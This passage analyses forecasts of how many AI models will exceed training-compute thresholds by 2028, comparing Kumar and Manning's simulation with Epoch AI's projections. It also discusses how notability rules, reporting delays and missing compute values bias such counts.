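Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with the total computing that developers devote to AI. One source put its growth at 3.4 times a year, and the database suggested 6.3 times. They used a weighted average of 4.1, giving the first figure three times the weight of the second. They assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

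Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total, the next tenfold range about 9 percent and the range below that about 1 percent. The total that year was 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the top range had 1.22 × 10²⁶. If its models averaged 1.5 × 10²⁵ each, there would be about eight of them. The simulation draws sizes at random within each range until the compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the largest model's share of the compute.

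The largest run's share of all training compute strongly affects how many models can be that large. If the share is half, there can be at most two, while a share of 5 percent allows up to 20. Historically, the share ranged from about 10 to 50 percent, apart from one outlier.

The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
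|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 is close to the midpoint between the first two medians. This is only weak evidence for the forecast, because the count had already reached about 30 when Kumar and Manning published it in April. They also ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell within the intervals. But they had chosen the simulation's settings using data from those same years, so this was an easier test than predicting counts for new years.

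Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the same database but a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and the number near the frontier. Its median forecast was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. The 2028 figure is 70 percent higher than Kumar and Manning's median for the same date, but within their interval.

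Both forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. His remark covers only one company, but outsiders had expected that company to be well above the threshold.

### Why these forecasts are lower bounds

Both forecasts count only notable models. This makes little difference near the frontier, where high cost or record performance usually qualifies a model at once, but it matters much more for models far below the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. The forecast could therefore use only about a quarter of these known models.

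By 2028, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be about three orders of magnitude below the largest, a gap similar to that of a 10²³ FLOP model in 2025. If the records then missed models at the same rate as they did for 10²³ FLOP models in 2025, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models would correspond to more than 600. This rough estimate suggests that the notability rules could matter more than the width of the forecast's interval.

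Epoch AI has also raised its citation threshold since Kumar and Manning collected their data. Their forecast could therefore look too high compared with the current number of notable models, even if developers had released exactly as many as predicted. Applying the old threshold to the new data would give a fairer comparison.

None of these counts is the number of models that the AI Act regulates. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act does not cover models released only outside the EU and may not apply to video generators. Three of the 33 models in Epoch AI's count are video generators. On the other hand, companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have their own duties under the Act, but Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one model.

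A threshold set relative to the largest model would cover a steadier number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest, with no clear rise between 2025 and 2028. However, a model could fall out of scope because newer models were larger, even though its own abilities and risks had not changed.

### Counts by country

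The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, uses Epoch AI's data on notable models to compare countries. National counts have the same weaknesses as counts above a threshold and are often much smaller. If a country has two notable models in a year, one model added late raises its total by half.

More than half of the models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025 were not notable, so a country could have several large models and still have a count of zero notable models. That count would be correct under the rules, but a poor measure of whether the country's companies can build large models. More thorough searching in one language could also raise a country's count, even if its developers released no more models than the year before.

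When a model is built jointly in two countries, counting it once for each makes the national figures add up to more than the world total. Counting half a model for each country avoids this. A comparison over several years, with a separate count of all recorded models above a fixed level of compute, would be much less sensitive to single entries.

### Fame, delay and missing values

Choosing models for their fame does not necessarily change the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues explain that little-cited models usually use less compute, so adding the same proportion of them to every period would lower the trend line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the selection differs over time. For example, little-known papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1970s, so adding every paper that researchers could find would add small models mostly at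 the recent end and make early growth look slower.

Analysts usually check for this by refitting the trend to different subsets. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3 times a year for OpenAI's largest models, 4.9 for Google DeepMind's and 7.1 for Meta's. In a later analysis of the causes of growth, Epoch AI got similar slopes for the top five, ten and 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. Such agreement shows that no single company or cut-off produces the result, but it can't reveal a bias in the whole database, since every subset comes from the same records.

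Late entry lowers the model counts for the latest years and makes the typical recent model look bigger, because Epoch AI adds the largest models first. Suppose developers release ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP and ten of 10²³ in a year. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 10²⁴. If only the large ones are in the database so far, the average is 10²⁵, and a trend line ending in that year will be too steep. A trend through the top five or ten models mostly avoids this problem.

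Different corrections for delay can produce very different forecasts. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to incomplete data. Its median scenario extends the 18 percent annual growth from 2010 to 2024 and reaches 162 new models in 2030. The high scenario assumes the recent fall is entirely due to delay, extends the 25 percent annual growth from 2010 to 2021 and reaches 310. A straight line through the data, which adds three or four models a year, reaches only 68.

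Kumar and Manning drop the last year, which is simple but loses the newest evidence. Comparing the database with an archived copy allows a better correction. If a copy from early 2025 had 60 models from 2024 and a copy from a year later had 90, the first copy had only two-thirds of the models found by then. An analyst could then raise the early 2026 count of 2025 models by half, as long as Epoch AI had not changed its rules or search methods in between.

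Missing compute values can bias a trend upward or downward, depending on which models lack them. In 2023 Epoch AI had 70 notable base models but compute values for only 44. Since 2010 the total had grown by 12 percent a year and the number with compute values by 18 percent, so part of the apparent growth in models above a threshold came from better coverage. Epoch AI extended both series to 2030 and got 155 models from the total and 140 from those with compute values. This difference is much smaller than the one between its scenarios.

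The decline in disclosure is harder to correct because it mainly affects the largest models. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez confirmed most of their estimates with the papers' authors. Now many values for leading developers' models are inferred or left blank. Leaving those models out removes points from the top of the chart and can make growth appear to slow. Estimates from benchmark scores tend to be too high for newer models, which makes growth look faster than it is.

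Random adjustments like those in the 2022 study widen the interval around a growth rate, but they can't correct an error that most of the recent values share. A more useful check is to fit the trend twice, with and without the values inferred from benchmark scores. If the two slopes differ noticeably, the result depends on the inferred values, and the analyst should report both slopes.
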